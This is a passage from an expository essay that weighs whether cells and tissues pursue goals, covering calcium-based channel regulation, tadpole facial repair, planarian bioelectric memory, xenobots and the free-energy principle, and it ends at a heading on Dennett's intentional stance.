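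This comes close to reaching the same goal by different means, since the rhythm returns without its usual support. But the ability has limits. O'Leary (2018), in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation*, points to later experiments in which the crab's circuit failed to compensate for a very long loss of input.

### A calcium sensor and an accumulated error

Calcium enters a nerve cell when it fires, so the average calcium level is a rough record of how active the cell has been. O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation* (2014), built a model in which calcium controls the production of channels. In simplified form, it has two equations for each type of channel:

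rate of change of *m* = (*T* − *C*) / *τ*

rate of change of *g* = (*m* − *g*) / *s*

*C* is the cell's average calcium level and *T* is the target level. *m* is the amount of RNA copied from the channel's gene, and *g* is the channel's conductance. *τ* sets how slowly the RNA responds to an error, and each type of channel has its own value. *s* sets how slowly the conductance follows the RNA, and it is the same for every type.

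Suppose a cell has two types of channel, and its calcium level equals their combined conductance minus a leak that makes the cell less active. The calcium target is 10, and *τ* is half as large for type 1 as for type 2, so type 1 responds twice as fast. Then the leak grows from 2 to 5.

| | Leak | Type 1 | Type 2 | Calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disturbance | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Just after it | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
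| After regulation | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Calcium drops to 7, leaving an error of 3. RNA for both channels builds up, and the conductances increase. As calcium rises, the error shrinks, and production levels off only when the error is zero. The cell then keeps its extra channels because the amount of RNA reflects the sum of all past errors, not just the current one. Engineers call this integral feedback. If production depended only on the current error, the extra channels would disappear as calcium approached the target, and calcium would stay permanently below it.

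Integral feedback also limits how a cell can regulate its channels. If each type of channel had its own sensor with a slightly different target, at least one sensor would always register an error, and its channels would increase or decrease without end. A heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures work against each other in the same way. O'Leary and colleagues therefore suggest that a single master regulator probably controls many types of channel together.

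When they started a model neuron 20 times with random conductances, it developed similar bursts every time, although its final conductances varied several-fold. They then joined three such neurons into a pyloric circuit. In 507 runs, 99.6% of the circuits developed a stable rhythm in the right order. Adding a leak to the pacemaker stopped the rhythm in nearly every circuit, but 93.5% recovered, even though each neuron corrects only its own calcium level and nothing in the model measures the rhythm. This success depended partly on the researchers, however, who had searched for values of *τ* that reliably produced the rhythm and adjusted some by hand.

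### When the same rule makes matters worse

Suppose the cell in the table loses all its type 2 channels instead, while the leak stays at 2. Calcium falls to 6, and the cell makes more type 1 channels until their conductance reaches 12, which brings calcium back to 10. But if the cell needs both types to burst, it still can't burst, even though its calcium is at the target.

O'Leary and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted channels from more realistic model neurons.

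| Normal behaviour | Deleted channel | Immediate effect | After regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | H channel | Silence | Bursts return |
| Bursts | Slow calcium channel | Silence in one cell, faster bursts in another | Bursts return to normal |
| Bursts | Transient calcium channel | Silence | Steady firing without bursts |
| Steady firing | Slow calcium channel | Slight change in rate | Rate recovers |
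| Steady firing | Transient calcium channel | Faster firing | Silence |

In the last case, the cell still fired after losing the channel, and the regulation itself then silenced it. This happened because deleting a calcium channel changes how much calcium enters with each pulse, so the old target now corresponds to a different pattern of activity.

Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, explain why the rule compensates for some disturbances and not others. It changes all the channels in fixed proportions, so it can move a cell only along one line in the space of possible conductances. This works for growth, since a bigger cell needs more of every channel, and may help explain how a lobster keeps the same pyloric rhythm while its neurons grow many times larger. Losing one type of channel, however, pushes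 the cell off the line, and the rule cannot move it sideways to bring it back.

The calcium signal also leaves out the order of the bursts. If LP and PY swapped places, each could still have the same average activity. Stolting and Beer therefore asked how such a signal could restore the right order. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design 100 simplified pyloric circuits, then to find regulators for each one. In 71 circuits, at least one regulator restored the rhythm after every disturbance they tested. In another 26, regulators restored it after only some of the disturbances, and in the remaining three they never did.

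The regulators succeeded when every setting they could reach that had the target level of activity produced a working circuit. Similarly, a hiker with only an altimeter can find the right village if nowhere else on the path is at the same height. On a different path, the hiker might stop at the wrong village.

Some failures of living nervous systems could have a similar cause. In Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy, a mutation disables one type of sodium channel. Animals with the condition make more of another type, but this doesn't restore normal function. O'Leary suggests that the neurons may detect the change in activity but not reorganise their channels in the right way. He also allows that the remaining channels may be unable to make up for some mutations.

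### What does "navigation" add to control theory?

O'Leary and colleagues write that a regulation rule has to "navigate this complex space", but they explain how it does so using only control theory, the engineering study of feedback. Once we have the equations, it isn't obvious what we gain by saying that the cell navigates towards a goal.

Defenders answer that we should judge the description by experiment. Fields and Levin treat statements about a system's goals as engineering claims, to be judged by how well they help us predict and control the system. Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, adds that a framework should not only fit existing results but also lead researchers to experiments they would not otherwise have tried. For a nerve cell, researchers would introduce obstacles that its ancestors never met, or change its goal and check whether it finds its way to the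 new one.

Researchers have already tried something like the first experiment. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* describes fruit flies whose memory neurons were engineered to make a bacterial sodium channel. The channel should have made the neurons more excitable, but it made them less so, and the flies could not learn to avoid an odour. The neurons reduced their own sodium channels in the region where pulses begin. Calcium entry in response to odours was normal in some parts of the cell when adult flies had made the bacterial channel for four days, but not when they had made it for two days or throughout development. The neurons therefore only partly overcame the unfamiliar obstacle.

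O'Leary and colleagues changed the goal by raising the calcium target in their models, and one model neuron switched from bursts to steady firing. Both experiments are informative, but neither depended on the idea of navigation. The fly researchers set out to test homeostasis, and control engineers routinely check how a system responds to disturbances and new targets.

A sceptic can also object that a controller with a fixed rule does not choose its means. The model neurons end up with different conductances because they start with different leaks, not because they compare routes and take the best. On this view, they are like rainwater that reaches the sea through different valleys depending on where it falls.

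The objection is strong against the model but weaker against living neurons, which seem to have more than one rule. Kulik, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis*, found that when fruit flies lose a potassium channel called Shal, their neurons switch on a set of genes specific to that loss. They propose that this response works alongside the activity-dependent one. Mature neurons can also increase some channels while reducing others, which a rule with fixed positive values of *τ* cannot do.

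Changing the rule can make a large difference. When O'Leary and colleagues added a leak to a bursting model neuron, the original rule left the time between bursts 47% longer. A different set of *τ* values kept the change within 5%, but the researchers found those values by testing more than 38,400 sets on a computer. If a living neuron switched to a better rule, we would still need to know whether it found the rule itself or inherited it.

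Fields and Levin call an insulin pump a simple robot, and it is a useful test case because nobody disputes how it works. They compare pumps, pacemakers and organs to the vehicles imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which seem to seek or avoid light because of simple wiring between their sensors and wheels. A smart pump measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose of insulin. It can bring blood sugar back to its target from different starting levels and after different meals, so it has some plasticity and persistence. If it received advance notice of a meal, it could dose early, causing a small dip in blood sugar to avoid a large peak later, which would count as a short detour.

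The pump can do very few things, though. It holds only insulin, so it can respond to low blood sugar only by giving less. If its tube kinks, a pump with integral feedback will keep increasing the dose even though no insulin reaches the body, and at best it will sound an alarm.

A pancreas can also release glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, and some of its cells can adjust their own machinery. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues note that insulin-releasing cells in mice can make up for the loss of an important potassium channel by producing other potassium channels, whereas the same cells in humans cannot. The mouse pancreas therefore has one feedback loop that regulates blood sugar and another that helps maintain the cells that do so. Thinking in terms of navigation gives us a reason to compare the pump and the pancreas by the obstacles each can overcome, but control theory can describe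 both loops.

Levin would probably accept much of this about the pump. He places systems on a scale according to the tools that work on them. For simple homeostatic circuits the tool is control theory, and an experimenter changes their behaviour by rewriting their set points. Systems further along the scale can be trained. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where neurons belong on the scale, and repeated disturbances could help settle it. Suppose a neuron stopped bursting when a drug blocked one channel, and then recovered. If it recovered faster when the drug was given again weeks later, a fixed rule that left no trace of the first exposure could not explain the improvement.

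## How do groups of cells reach the right anatomy from the wrong starting point?

Groups of cells can correct an abnormal anatomy by growing, dying, moving or changing shape until little difference from the normal form remains. Biologists can locate an animal in anatomical space by measuring it. For a tadpole's face, one coordinate might be the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head, and another the ratio of the eye's length to its width. A birth defect puts the tadpole outside the normal region of that space, and its cells may bring it back.

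Fields and Levin call such a return anatomical homeostasis. To judge whether it counts as intelligence, we need to ask of each experiment whether the end state stayed the same, whether the cells took an unusual path to it, and whether the disturbance was new to the animal's lineage, as barium was to the flatworms.

### Tadpoles with misshapen faces

According to Fields and Levin, tadpoles with scrambled faces become largely normal frogs because their eyes, jaws and other organs travel along new paths, sometimes overshooting and coming back. In the original experiment, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) disabled a proton pump in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which changed the cells' voltage and acidity and produced many kinds of facial defects. The team tracked landmarks on the tadpoles' faces and found that some defects shrank over time, and that misplaced parts moved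 differently from the same parts in normal tadpoles. They measured this correction before metamorphosis, while the animals still had tadpole faces.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tried four other disturbances. They exposed embryos to one of three chemicals, or injected one side of the embryo with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They then compared the cartilage of younger and older tadpoles, all before metamorphosis.

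| Disturbance | Defects counted | Younger tadpoles | Older tadpoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, a dopamine blocker | Severe | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| Cartilage-hindering molecule | Any noticeable | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | Severe | At least 90% | At least 90% |

The tadpoles treated with thioridazine improved most. On average, their nostrils began more than 10° from the normal angle and ended less than 3° from it. The error in the shape of the left eye fell by about two-thirds, and the corners of the mouth became indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles.

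The tadpoles did not correct every defect. ICI 118,551 often left pieces of cartilage missing, and the tadpoles never made them, although they could reshape the cartilage they had. Some tadpoles treated with thioridazine corrected one eye but not the other. In tadpoles injected on the left side, the right corner of the mouth moved closer to its normal angle while the left corner moved further from it.

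The corrections also seem to depend on separate mechanisms. When Pinet and colleagues gave pergolide, a drug that increases dopamine signalling, to thioridazine-treated tadpoles, the nostrils no longer returned to their normal angle but the eyes still recovered their shape. A single signal measuring the error across the whole face would not easily produce this result. Pergolide also disturbed the nostrils of tadpoles that had not received thioridazine, so the machinery that repairs a face probably maintains a normal one too.

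This makes it harder to say whether the problem was new. No ancestor of these frogs was exposed to thioridazine, but nostrils slightly out of place are probably common. Untreated tadpoles differ from one another when young and become more alike as they grow. The treated tadpoles may have corrected unusually large errors with an everyday process.

Correction can fail even when the main parts are present. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, exposed embryos to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The tadpoles had the main jaw cartilages, but these were misshapen, and the defects either persisted or grew worse. The front of the lower jaw became more cramped in every ivermectin tadpole. Their eyes were normally shaped at first but became misshapen later, while tadpoles of the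 same age that had been exposed to thioridazine were improving.

Jones and colleagues noticed that the ivermectin tadpoles had too few nerves in the face and the thioridazine tadpoles had too many, and suggested that nerves may help start the repair. Someone who defends the navigation view could argue instead that ivermectin changed the tadpoles' target anatomy. But the same argument could be made about any failure, so it needs separate evidence. For example, researchers could injure the altered faces and see whether they return to the same abnormal shape.

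### Newts with oversized cells

Newt kidneys provide stronger evidence that cells can reach the same anatomy by different means. The embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser (1945) studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which have larger cells but bodies of about normal size. *What determines cell size?* describes his finding that five or six cells form the wall of a kidney tubule, in cross-section, in an ordinary newt. In a newt with five sets of chromosomes, two flattened, curved cells enclosed a tubule of similar diameter. Fields and Levin add that when the cells are very large, a single cell wraps around itself and leaves a channel down the middle. Cells normally form a tubule by joining side by side, but a lone cell has to bend its internal skeleton.

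The cells reached the same anatomy by different means, but the disturbance may not have been new to their lineage. Amphibians have gained extra sets of chromosomes many times in their evolution, and *Xenopus laevis* descends from an ancestor that did so. A lineage in which this keeps happening has some use for organs that tolerate large cells.

The tubule's diameter also need not be a goal. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* calls the rule that larger cells do not make a larger animal "Fankhauser's Law", and explains it with Lewis Wolpert's theory of development. Cells at one end of a tissue release a morphogen, a chemical that thins out with distance, and other cells develop according to how much of it reaches them. The size of the body part therefore doesn't depend on the size of its cells, just as the goalposts on a football pitch stay the same distance apart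 whether the players are fat or thin.

In the simplest case the concentration at distance *x* from the source is

*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ e^(−*x*/*λ*)

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the source and *λ* is a length that depends on how fast the chemical spreads and breaks down. Suppose *λ* is 100 micrometres. Cells form one kind of tissue where the concentration is above half of *C*₀, a second kind between a half and a quarter, and a third kind below a quarter. The boundaries then lie 69 and 139 micrometres from the source, and a strip 208 micrometres long has three equal parts. Cell size does not appear in the equation. If the cells double in length, half as many fit into each part, but the boundaries stay where they are.

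This simple gradient fails when the tissue gets smaller. In a strip cut to 104 micrometres, the second boundary would lie beyond the end, so the third tissue would never form. The half-sized strip would have all three parts only if *λ* also fell by half. Yet an early human embryo that splits can become two whole twins, which Levin treats as another example of cells recognising that they are off the normal path.

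Developmental biologists call this ability to make a whole from a part regulative development, and chemical gradients can explain it if they adjust to the size of the tissue. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model of a flatworm in which directed transport carries chemicals through the tissue and the gradients re-form at almost any scale. The model predicted how often flatworm fragments would grow abnormal bodies, and it correctly predicted the results of new kinds of cut. Levin co-wrote the paper, but the gradients in the model assemble themselves and do not rely on a stored picture of the finished worm.

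Nematode worms are an exception to Fankhauser's Law because their cells divide in a nearly fixed sequence. Even where organs do keep their size, size may not be what the body regulates. When one kidney fails, the other often grows larger cells and becomes a larger but otherwise normal kidney, which keeps the total work of the kidneys roughly constant.

### Salamander limbs that stop growing

If a salamander loses part of a leg, it regrows the missing part and stops. Fields and Levin emphasise that this happens wherever the cut falls, so the cells can regrow the same limb from many starting points. Fields and Levin compare the process to a loop in which the cells test the current shape, act on it, and stop when the limb is complete. Limb loss is a familiar problem for salamanders, since young axolotls often bite off one another's legs.

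A local rule would also make the growth stop. Suppose each cell stores its position between shoulder and fingertip, and cells divide wherever two neighbours have positions that are not normally adjacent. After a cut at the elbow, new cells fill in the positions from elbow to fingertip. Growth ends when no gaps remain, and no cell has to compare the whole limb with a plan.

Experiments with vitamin A help to separate the two explanations. In 1982 Malcolm Maden reported that axolotls treated with it after amputation near the hand could regrow an entire limb from the stump, including a second upper arm and elbow. A local rule predicts this if vitamin A resets the cells at the wound to the position of the shoulder. If regrowth depended on a comparison with the whole limb, the second upper arm should not have grown, because the animal already had one. One can still say that vitamin A changed the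 goal, but the goal would then belong to the cells in the stump and not to the limb.

### How a flatworm comes to have two heads

The most important evidence for stored anatomical goals comes from planarians, the flatworms from the barium experiments. When a worm's head and tail are cut off, the middle piece grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* compares this to a bar magnet, which keeps its north and south ends when cut. Each cut separates cells that were neighbours, yet those on one side make a head and those on the other make a tail, so a cell's position alone can't determine which one it makes.

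The usual explanation is the Wnt pathway, a set of chemical signals. According to *An insight into planarian regeneration*, genes that promote Wnt signalling are active in a planarian worm's tail, and genes that inhibit it are active in the head. If researchers suppress *β-catenin-1*, a gene in this pathway, the worm grows a head at any wound.

This doesn't explain why the two wounds differ. The *wnt1* gene becomes active at both. According to *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity* (Durant, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), the only gene known to respond differently at the two ends during the first day is *notum*, a Wnt inhibitor that switches on at the front wound after six hours. Levin's group looked for an earlier difference in the cells' voltages.

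Cells share voltage through gap junctions, pores that let ions pass from one cell to the next. Nogi and Levin (2005) linked these pores to where heads and tails form, and Oviedo and colleagues (2010) found that briefly blocking them could produce worms with a head at each end. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) followed such worms through repeated cuts. They removed the heads and tails of genetically identical worms and put the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for the first three days. They then moved the pieces to plain water and examined them after three weeks.

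Of 593 pieces treated with octanol, about 25% grew two heads, 72% grew into worms that looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape. The drug had also affected the normal-looking worms, though the researchers at first assumed it had not. When they cut 155 of them again in plain water, 23% of the pieces grew two heads. Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, so these worms had kept some trace of the treatment for weeks. All 100 of the two-headed worms that the team cut again regrew both heads, and further cuts over several months gave the same result.

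A normal-looking worm in this experiment therefore had about a one in four chance of growing two heads each time it was cut. Two-headed worms did not change back by themselves, so if a researcher started with 100 normal-looking worms and kept one piece of each after every cut, about 56 would still have one head after two cuts and about 6 after ten. This looks more like a plan that has become indefinite than a stored plan for two heads.

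### What the voltage pattern stores

A two-headed worm could regrow two heads every time even if voltage didn't store the plan for its body. Both ends of its body contain head-like tissue, so when someone removes the heads, both wounds border on tissue with head-like chemistry. The remaining anatomy may be enough to preserve the two-headed form, so these worms may not be the best evidence that voltage stores the plan.

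The normal-looking worms are stronger evidence because Durant and colleagues found no difference between them and untreated worms in their tissues, in the activity of the main head and tail genes, or in the distribution of stem cells. The pattern of voltage across the body did differ. However, the voltage dye shows only the outermost 50 micrometres of the worm, and the team could have missed a chemical difference because it checked only a handful of genes.

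Experiments that change the voltage directly make a coincidence unlikely. In the 2019 experiments, Durant and colleagues depolarised the wounded tissue for only the first three hours after the cut. Gene activity had changed by the sixth hour, and worms later grew two heads even though the chemicals had washed out. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes depolarising worms with ivermectin and extra chloride, which also produced two heads. SCH-28080, a drug that makes cells more negative, produced worms with no head.

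Durant and colleagues also treated two-headed worms with SCH-28080 and report that this reset their later regrowth to normal. The drug suppresses heads in ordinary worms, so the loss of one of the two heads is unsurprising. The lasting return to a single head matters more, because it suggests that the drug changed what the worms would build the next time they regrew.

Voltage could even override what gene activity seemed to have already determined. Two days after a cut, cells at the rear wound of an untreated worm had switched on a gene typical of tails. When the team added octanol at this point, the gene's activity disappeared by day five in three of ten worms and weakened in three more.

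The voltage appears to act first, and the Wnt genes then carry the difference forward, so these findings don't replace the Wnt explanation. How much the voltage pattern specifies remains uncertain. Choosing between one head and two takes no more information than a light switch stores, and a switch controls a lamp without containing a plan of it. Levin calls the voltage pattern a memory of the target anatomy, but to fully support that description, the pattern would also have to specify features such as shape and size. Whether it would then represent the anatomy in the philosophers' sense is also disputed.

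### Heads shaped like those of other species

One experiment suggests that the electrical network influences shape. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, researchers cut the heads off *Girardia dorotocephala*, a planarian with a pointed head, and briefly exposed the worms to octanol. Some regrew heads like those of three other species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, *Dugesia japonica* and *Polycelis felina*. Brain shape and stem cell distribution also changed, although the worms' genes did not. Fields and Levin put the evolutionary distance between the species at 100 to 150 million years.

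*Collective intelligence* describes these forms as attractors in anatomical space that the worm would not normally visit. On this view, the cells can build several kinds of head, and their electrical connections affect which one they make. Alternatively, flatworm heads may differ along only a few dimensions, such as how pointed they are, and disrupted growth might produce a range of shapes along them. One of the few known species used for comparison would then always be the closest match, whatever shape the odd head took. If the attractor explanation is right, the heads should cluster around the other species' shapes, with few in between. The attractor explanation is more plausible because the brains also match and because a computer simulation of the growing cells reproduced the head shapes.

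After regeneration had finished, the worms gradually remodelled their new heads back to the shape normal for *G. dorotocephala*. The octanol had thus changed how the cells developed without removing their tendency to return to the usual shape. That return is stronger evidence of a fixed goal than the initial change in head shape.

### Has a two-headed worm made a mistake?

The two kinds of altered flatworm help to distinguish an error from a new goal. A system that has made an error should move back towards its old state when it can, as the worms with foreign heads did. If it has acquired a new goal, it should return to the new state after a disturbance. The two-headed worms regrow both heads after injury, and they stay two-headed when they reproduce by splitting in half.

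Levin also describes what deer farmers call trophic memory, in which a wound to one branch of an antler leads to an extra branch at the same place in later years. Deer shed their antlers every year, so the damaged tissue cannot be what stores the location. Levin suggests that cells in the scalp, where the antler grows, retain it for months. This rules out the simplest explanation of the two-headed worm, that the body copies whatever is already there.

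A two-headed worm therefore has a new goal by the cybernetic definition, but not if a goal is what natural selection shaped a mechanism to achieve. Flatworms evolved to have one head and one tail, so by the second definition the two-headed worm is reliably repeating a mistake. Nobody would say that a photocopier with a scratched lens aims to draw lines just because it puts the same line on every page.

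The normal-looking worms fit neither description well, because each piece cut from them regenerates with one head or two by chance. If every lasting state of a system counts as its goal, these worms have a goal that permits two quite different bodies, and it is hard to say what would count as missing it.

### Bodies with no history of selection

Levin's group has also made living things whose shapes natural selection never favoured. To make these xenobots, researchers remove skin cells from a frog embryo and let them develop on their own. The cells gather into a small ball and grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that make the ball swim. Fields and Levin report that xenobots can regenerate after damage. Xenobots can also copy themselves by pushing loose frog cells into piles, which then become new xenobots.

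In 2023 Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues made similar bodies, called anthrobots, from the airway cells of adult humans. The anthrobots varied in size and shape, and some swam in straight lines while others circled. When the researchers put clusters of anthrobots over a scratch in a sheet of human neurons, the neurons grew back across the gap beneath the clusters.

The conditions were new to both lineages, more clearly so than in any other experiment here. But a fixed goal is hard to identify. Nobody knew beforehand what shape the cells would make, and a variety of anthrobots formed under the same conditions. If we define the goal as whatever shape appears, the cells can't fail to reach it. A xenobot that regains its shape after a cut is better evidence of a goal, although a drop of water also becomes round again after it is disturbed.

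The parts of these bodies do have a history of selection. Cilia on a frog embryo's skin and in a human airway move mucus along a surface. When the same cells form an unattached ball with their cilia on the outside, the beating moves the ball instead. Biologists have known for decades that pieces of early frog embryos become round and grow cilia in a dish. These facts explain the swimming without appealing to a goal or to the non-physical source of form that Levin has more recently proposed, but much of the bodies' later behaviour still needs study.

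### Goals or local rules?

*Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) contrasts two ways to produce a complex body. In an open-loop process, many parts follow simple rules and a pattern emerges, as in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. The pattern can be elaborate, but it is very hard to work out which rule changes would produce a different one. A closed-loop process uses feedback to approach a set point. An engineer can change the set point and leave the details to the system.

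Levin thinks standard developmental biology relies too heavily on the open-loop picture. But local rules can contain feedback, so systems that follow them aren't necessarily open-loop. *Notum* and *β-catenin* regulate each other in a loop, and the position rule in the salamander's leg keeps acting until the gaps are gone. Such systems correct errors without storing the final shape. To distinguish stored goals from local feedback, researchers need cases where the two should produce different results.

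| Experiment | If cells compare the anatomy with a stored goal | If cells follow local signals |
|---|---|---|
| Put organs in an arrangement no ancestor had | They should reach normal places by new routes | They should do so only where the local signals still point the right way |
| Change the signals in one region | Other cells should limit the error | The region should build what its new signals specify, even a duplicate |
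| Change the stored pattern briefly | The body should build and maintain a new form | The old form should return, unless the signals have more than one stable state |

The tadpoles partly meet the first condition for stored goals, but local signals better explain the faces that stayed wrong or grew worse, as well as the salamander's second upper arm. The lasting effect of octanol on flatworms is the best evidence for stored goals, though a chemical switch with two stable states could also produce it. In continuing research on local signals, *The planarian dorsal–ventral boundary regulates anterior–posterior axis growth and patterning* (Maybrun, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) connects growth between head and tail to the boundary between the worm's back and belly.

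*Collective intelligence* proposes an experiment whose outcome no existing model predicts. Researchers would replace half of a flatworm's stem cells with those of a species with a differently shaped head, then cut the head off. The worm might grow the head of one species or a form in between. Or the head might keep changing, as each set of cells remodels it towards its own species' shape.

Levin raises a similar problem about mixtures of frog and axolotl cells. Young axolotls have front legs and young tadpoles do not, yet nobody can tell from the two genomes whether the mixture would have them. Levin presents this as a failure of the molecular approach, but the idea of a stored goal doesn't predict the outcome either, because it doesn't specify which species' goal would prevail. If researchers could correctly predict a mixed flatworm's head from its voltage pattern before making the cut,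 they would have much better evidence that the pattern is a target and not just a switch.

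## Who decides what the space is, and what makes a state a goal?

According to Fields and Levin, a system makes its own problem spaces by grouping things it senses that tend to change together. A state is a goal if the system acts in ways that make the state likely. Scientists can only model those spaces and goals from outside, and two scientists may build different models that work equally well. The two-headed flatworm, for example, has either reached a goal or made a mistake, depending on who sets the goal.

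Fields and Levin derive their answer from active inference, a theory whose mathematical core is the free-energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed this principle as an account of the brain. He and others have since extended it to anything that lasts long enough for someone to identify it.

### The boundary between a system and its surroundings

The derivation starts with a Markov blanket, a set of states that lies between the inside of a system and the outside. If we already know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. In symbols,

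p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

where the vertical bar means "given".

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of independence with a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A neighbour's cat can set it off. But if you know that something moved, finding out that it was the cat doesn't change your estimate of whether the alarm rang, so the movement "screens off" the alarm from the cat.

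For Fields and Levin, an organism's blanket consists of everything through which it senses and acts. A cell's membrane is the part of its blanket that has a position in physical space, but most blanket states record other quantities, such as temperature or the concentration of a chemical. The organism and its environment are on opposite sides of the same blanket, so the organism's actions are its environment's perceptions.

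### Free energy and goals

The next step is that the system acts to reduce its variational free energy, which measures how badly a model fits what the system senses. The model is a set of probabilities for what is outside and what it will cause the system to sense. The formula is

*F* = KL[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *y*)] − ln *p*(*y*)

Here *y* is what the system senses, *x* is the outside cause, *p* is the model and *q* is the system's current belief about *x*. The first term is the mismatch between that belief and the best belief the model allows, given *y*. It is zero when the two agree. The second term, −ln *p*(*y*), is called surprise and is large when *y* is improbable under the model. The mismatch can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

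Suppose a bacterium has one receptor for sugar. In its model, sugar is nearby 90% of the time. The receptor is active 80% of the time when sugar is nearby and 20% of the time when it is not. The receptor is currently inactive, which has a probability of 26% in the model.

| | Belief that sugar is nearby | Mismatch | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor inactive, belief unchanged | 90% | 0.12 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
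| Receptor inactive, belief corrected | 69% | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Cell has moved, receptor active, belief corrected | 97% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bacterium can lower its free energy slightly by correcting its belief, and much more by swimming until the receptor becomes active. "Belief" is a technical term here, and could refer to the amount of some protein in the cell, provided the amount corresponds to a probability.

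Sugar counts as a goal in this example only because the model gives it a probability of 90%. If we change that number to 10%, an active receptor becomes the surprising reading, and the cell moves away from sugar under the same formula. The goal therefore comes from an expectation in the model, not from reducing free energy.

Natural selection could explain why bacteria have this expectation, since those that swam away from sugar would have left fewer descendants. But a scientist can't observe a bacterium's expectations directly and has to infer them from where it tends to go. The formula lets us describe a proposed goal precisely, but it gives us little help in finding the goal.

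### How sensors become spaces

An organism senses too many things to model every combination of them. Fields and Levin argue that organisms instead build partial models, each covering one space, which is a set of variables that vary together.

Imagine a single cell in a pond with sensors for sugar, amino acids, light and warmth. The sugar and amino acids leak from rotting leaves scattered at every depth, and the light and warmth come from the sun.

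| Moment | Sugar | Amino acids | Light | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | High | Low | Low |
| 4 | High | High | High | High |

Four sensors with two readings each allow 16 combinations, but only four occur, so the cell needs only two numbers, one for food and one for sunlight. The reduction grows quickly with finer sensors. If each sensor had ten readings, there would be 10,000 combinations, which the cell could replace with two numbers with ten possible values each.

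Actions help establish which variables belong together. Fields and Levin suggest that even a simple system can work out a space by noting which of its actions cancel a change in what it senses. If sinking reverses a rise in both light and warmth, a cell can treat sinking as a move along a single sunlight scale. A system that doesn't yet know what its actions do can try them at random, as human infants do when they babble and wave their arms. Fields and Levin compare this to bacteria tumbling into new directions.

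Fields and Levin think animals arrive at ordinary three-dimensional space in the same way, because the apparent positions of objects vary together as the animal moves. The pond cell never needs that space. It has a food scale and a sunlight scale, and nothing in its sensors corresponds to north or east.

This is an appealing account of how a system could find the structure in what it senses, but it starts from a fixed list of sensors and actions. It is also easier to apply to a swimming cell than to gene-expression space. A cell contains thousands of kinds of transcript, but it may not have a sensor for each, or group them as a biologist's software does.

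### What an outsider can know

A biologist with a microscope would probably describe the pond cell as moving through three dimensions. That description could predict the cell's path well even though the cell doesn't use those dimensions. Fields and Levin have this situation in mind when they say that problem spaces depend on an observer, which can be the system itself or a scientist studying it.

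Fields and Levin go further and argue that no experiment could settle which spaces a system uses, because an experimenter is part of the system's environment and has access only to the outer side of its blanket. They compare the task to working out the design of a computer program from its inputs, outputs and use of resources. At best, the experimenter can find a model that fits, in terms they already have. The model may also change with scale. At the scale of the whole animal, the mammalian hippocampus serves as a reference for space and time, but at the scale of nearby networks of neurons, it generates correlations between pulses.

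Fields and Levin correctly say that other sciences face the same limit. Nobody has direct access to the inside of an electron either. But the limit also weakens their own claims. They suggest, for example, that body tissue keeps track of its own layout, with electrical activity in its surface layers acting as "a kind of 'retina'". As evidence they mention that a tail grafted onto the wrong part of an amphibian's body can turn into a limb, which suits the new location better. Tissue that responded only to chemical signals from its new neighbours would produce the same result as tissue that monitored the whole body. By their own argument, the most anyone can show is that it is more useful to describe the tissue as monitoring the whole body.

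Fields and Levin also write that an estimate of a system's intelligence is in effect "an IQ test for the observer". Someone who sees no intelligence in a slime mould may have looked in the wrong space. They therefore reject Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain its behaviour. They think the rule biases researchers towards underestimating intelligence.

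The comparison works only if observers can fail the test both by missing intelligence and by seeing it where there is none. If failing to find intelligence always counted against the observer and finding it never did, the result would be fixed in advance. Fields and Levin do allow for the second mistake, because they want scientists to judge each proposed goal by how well it helps them predict and control the system.

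### Dennett's intentional stance

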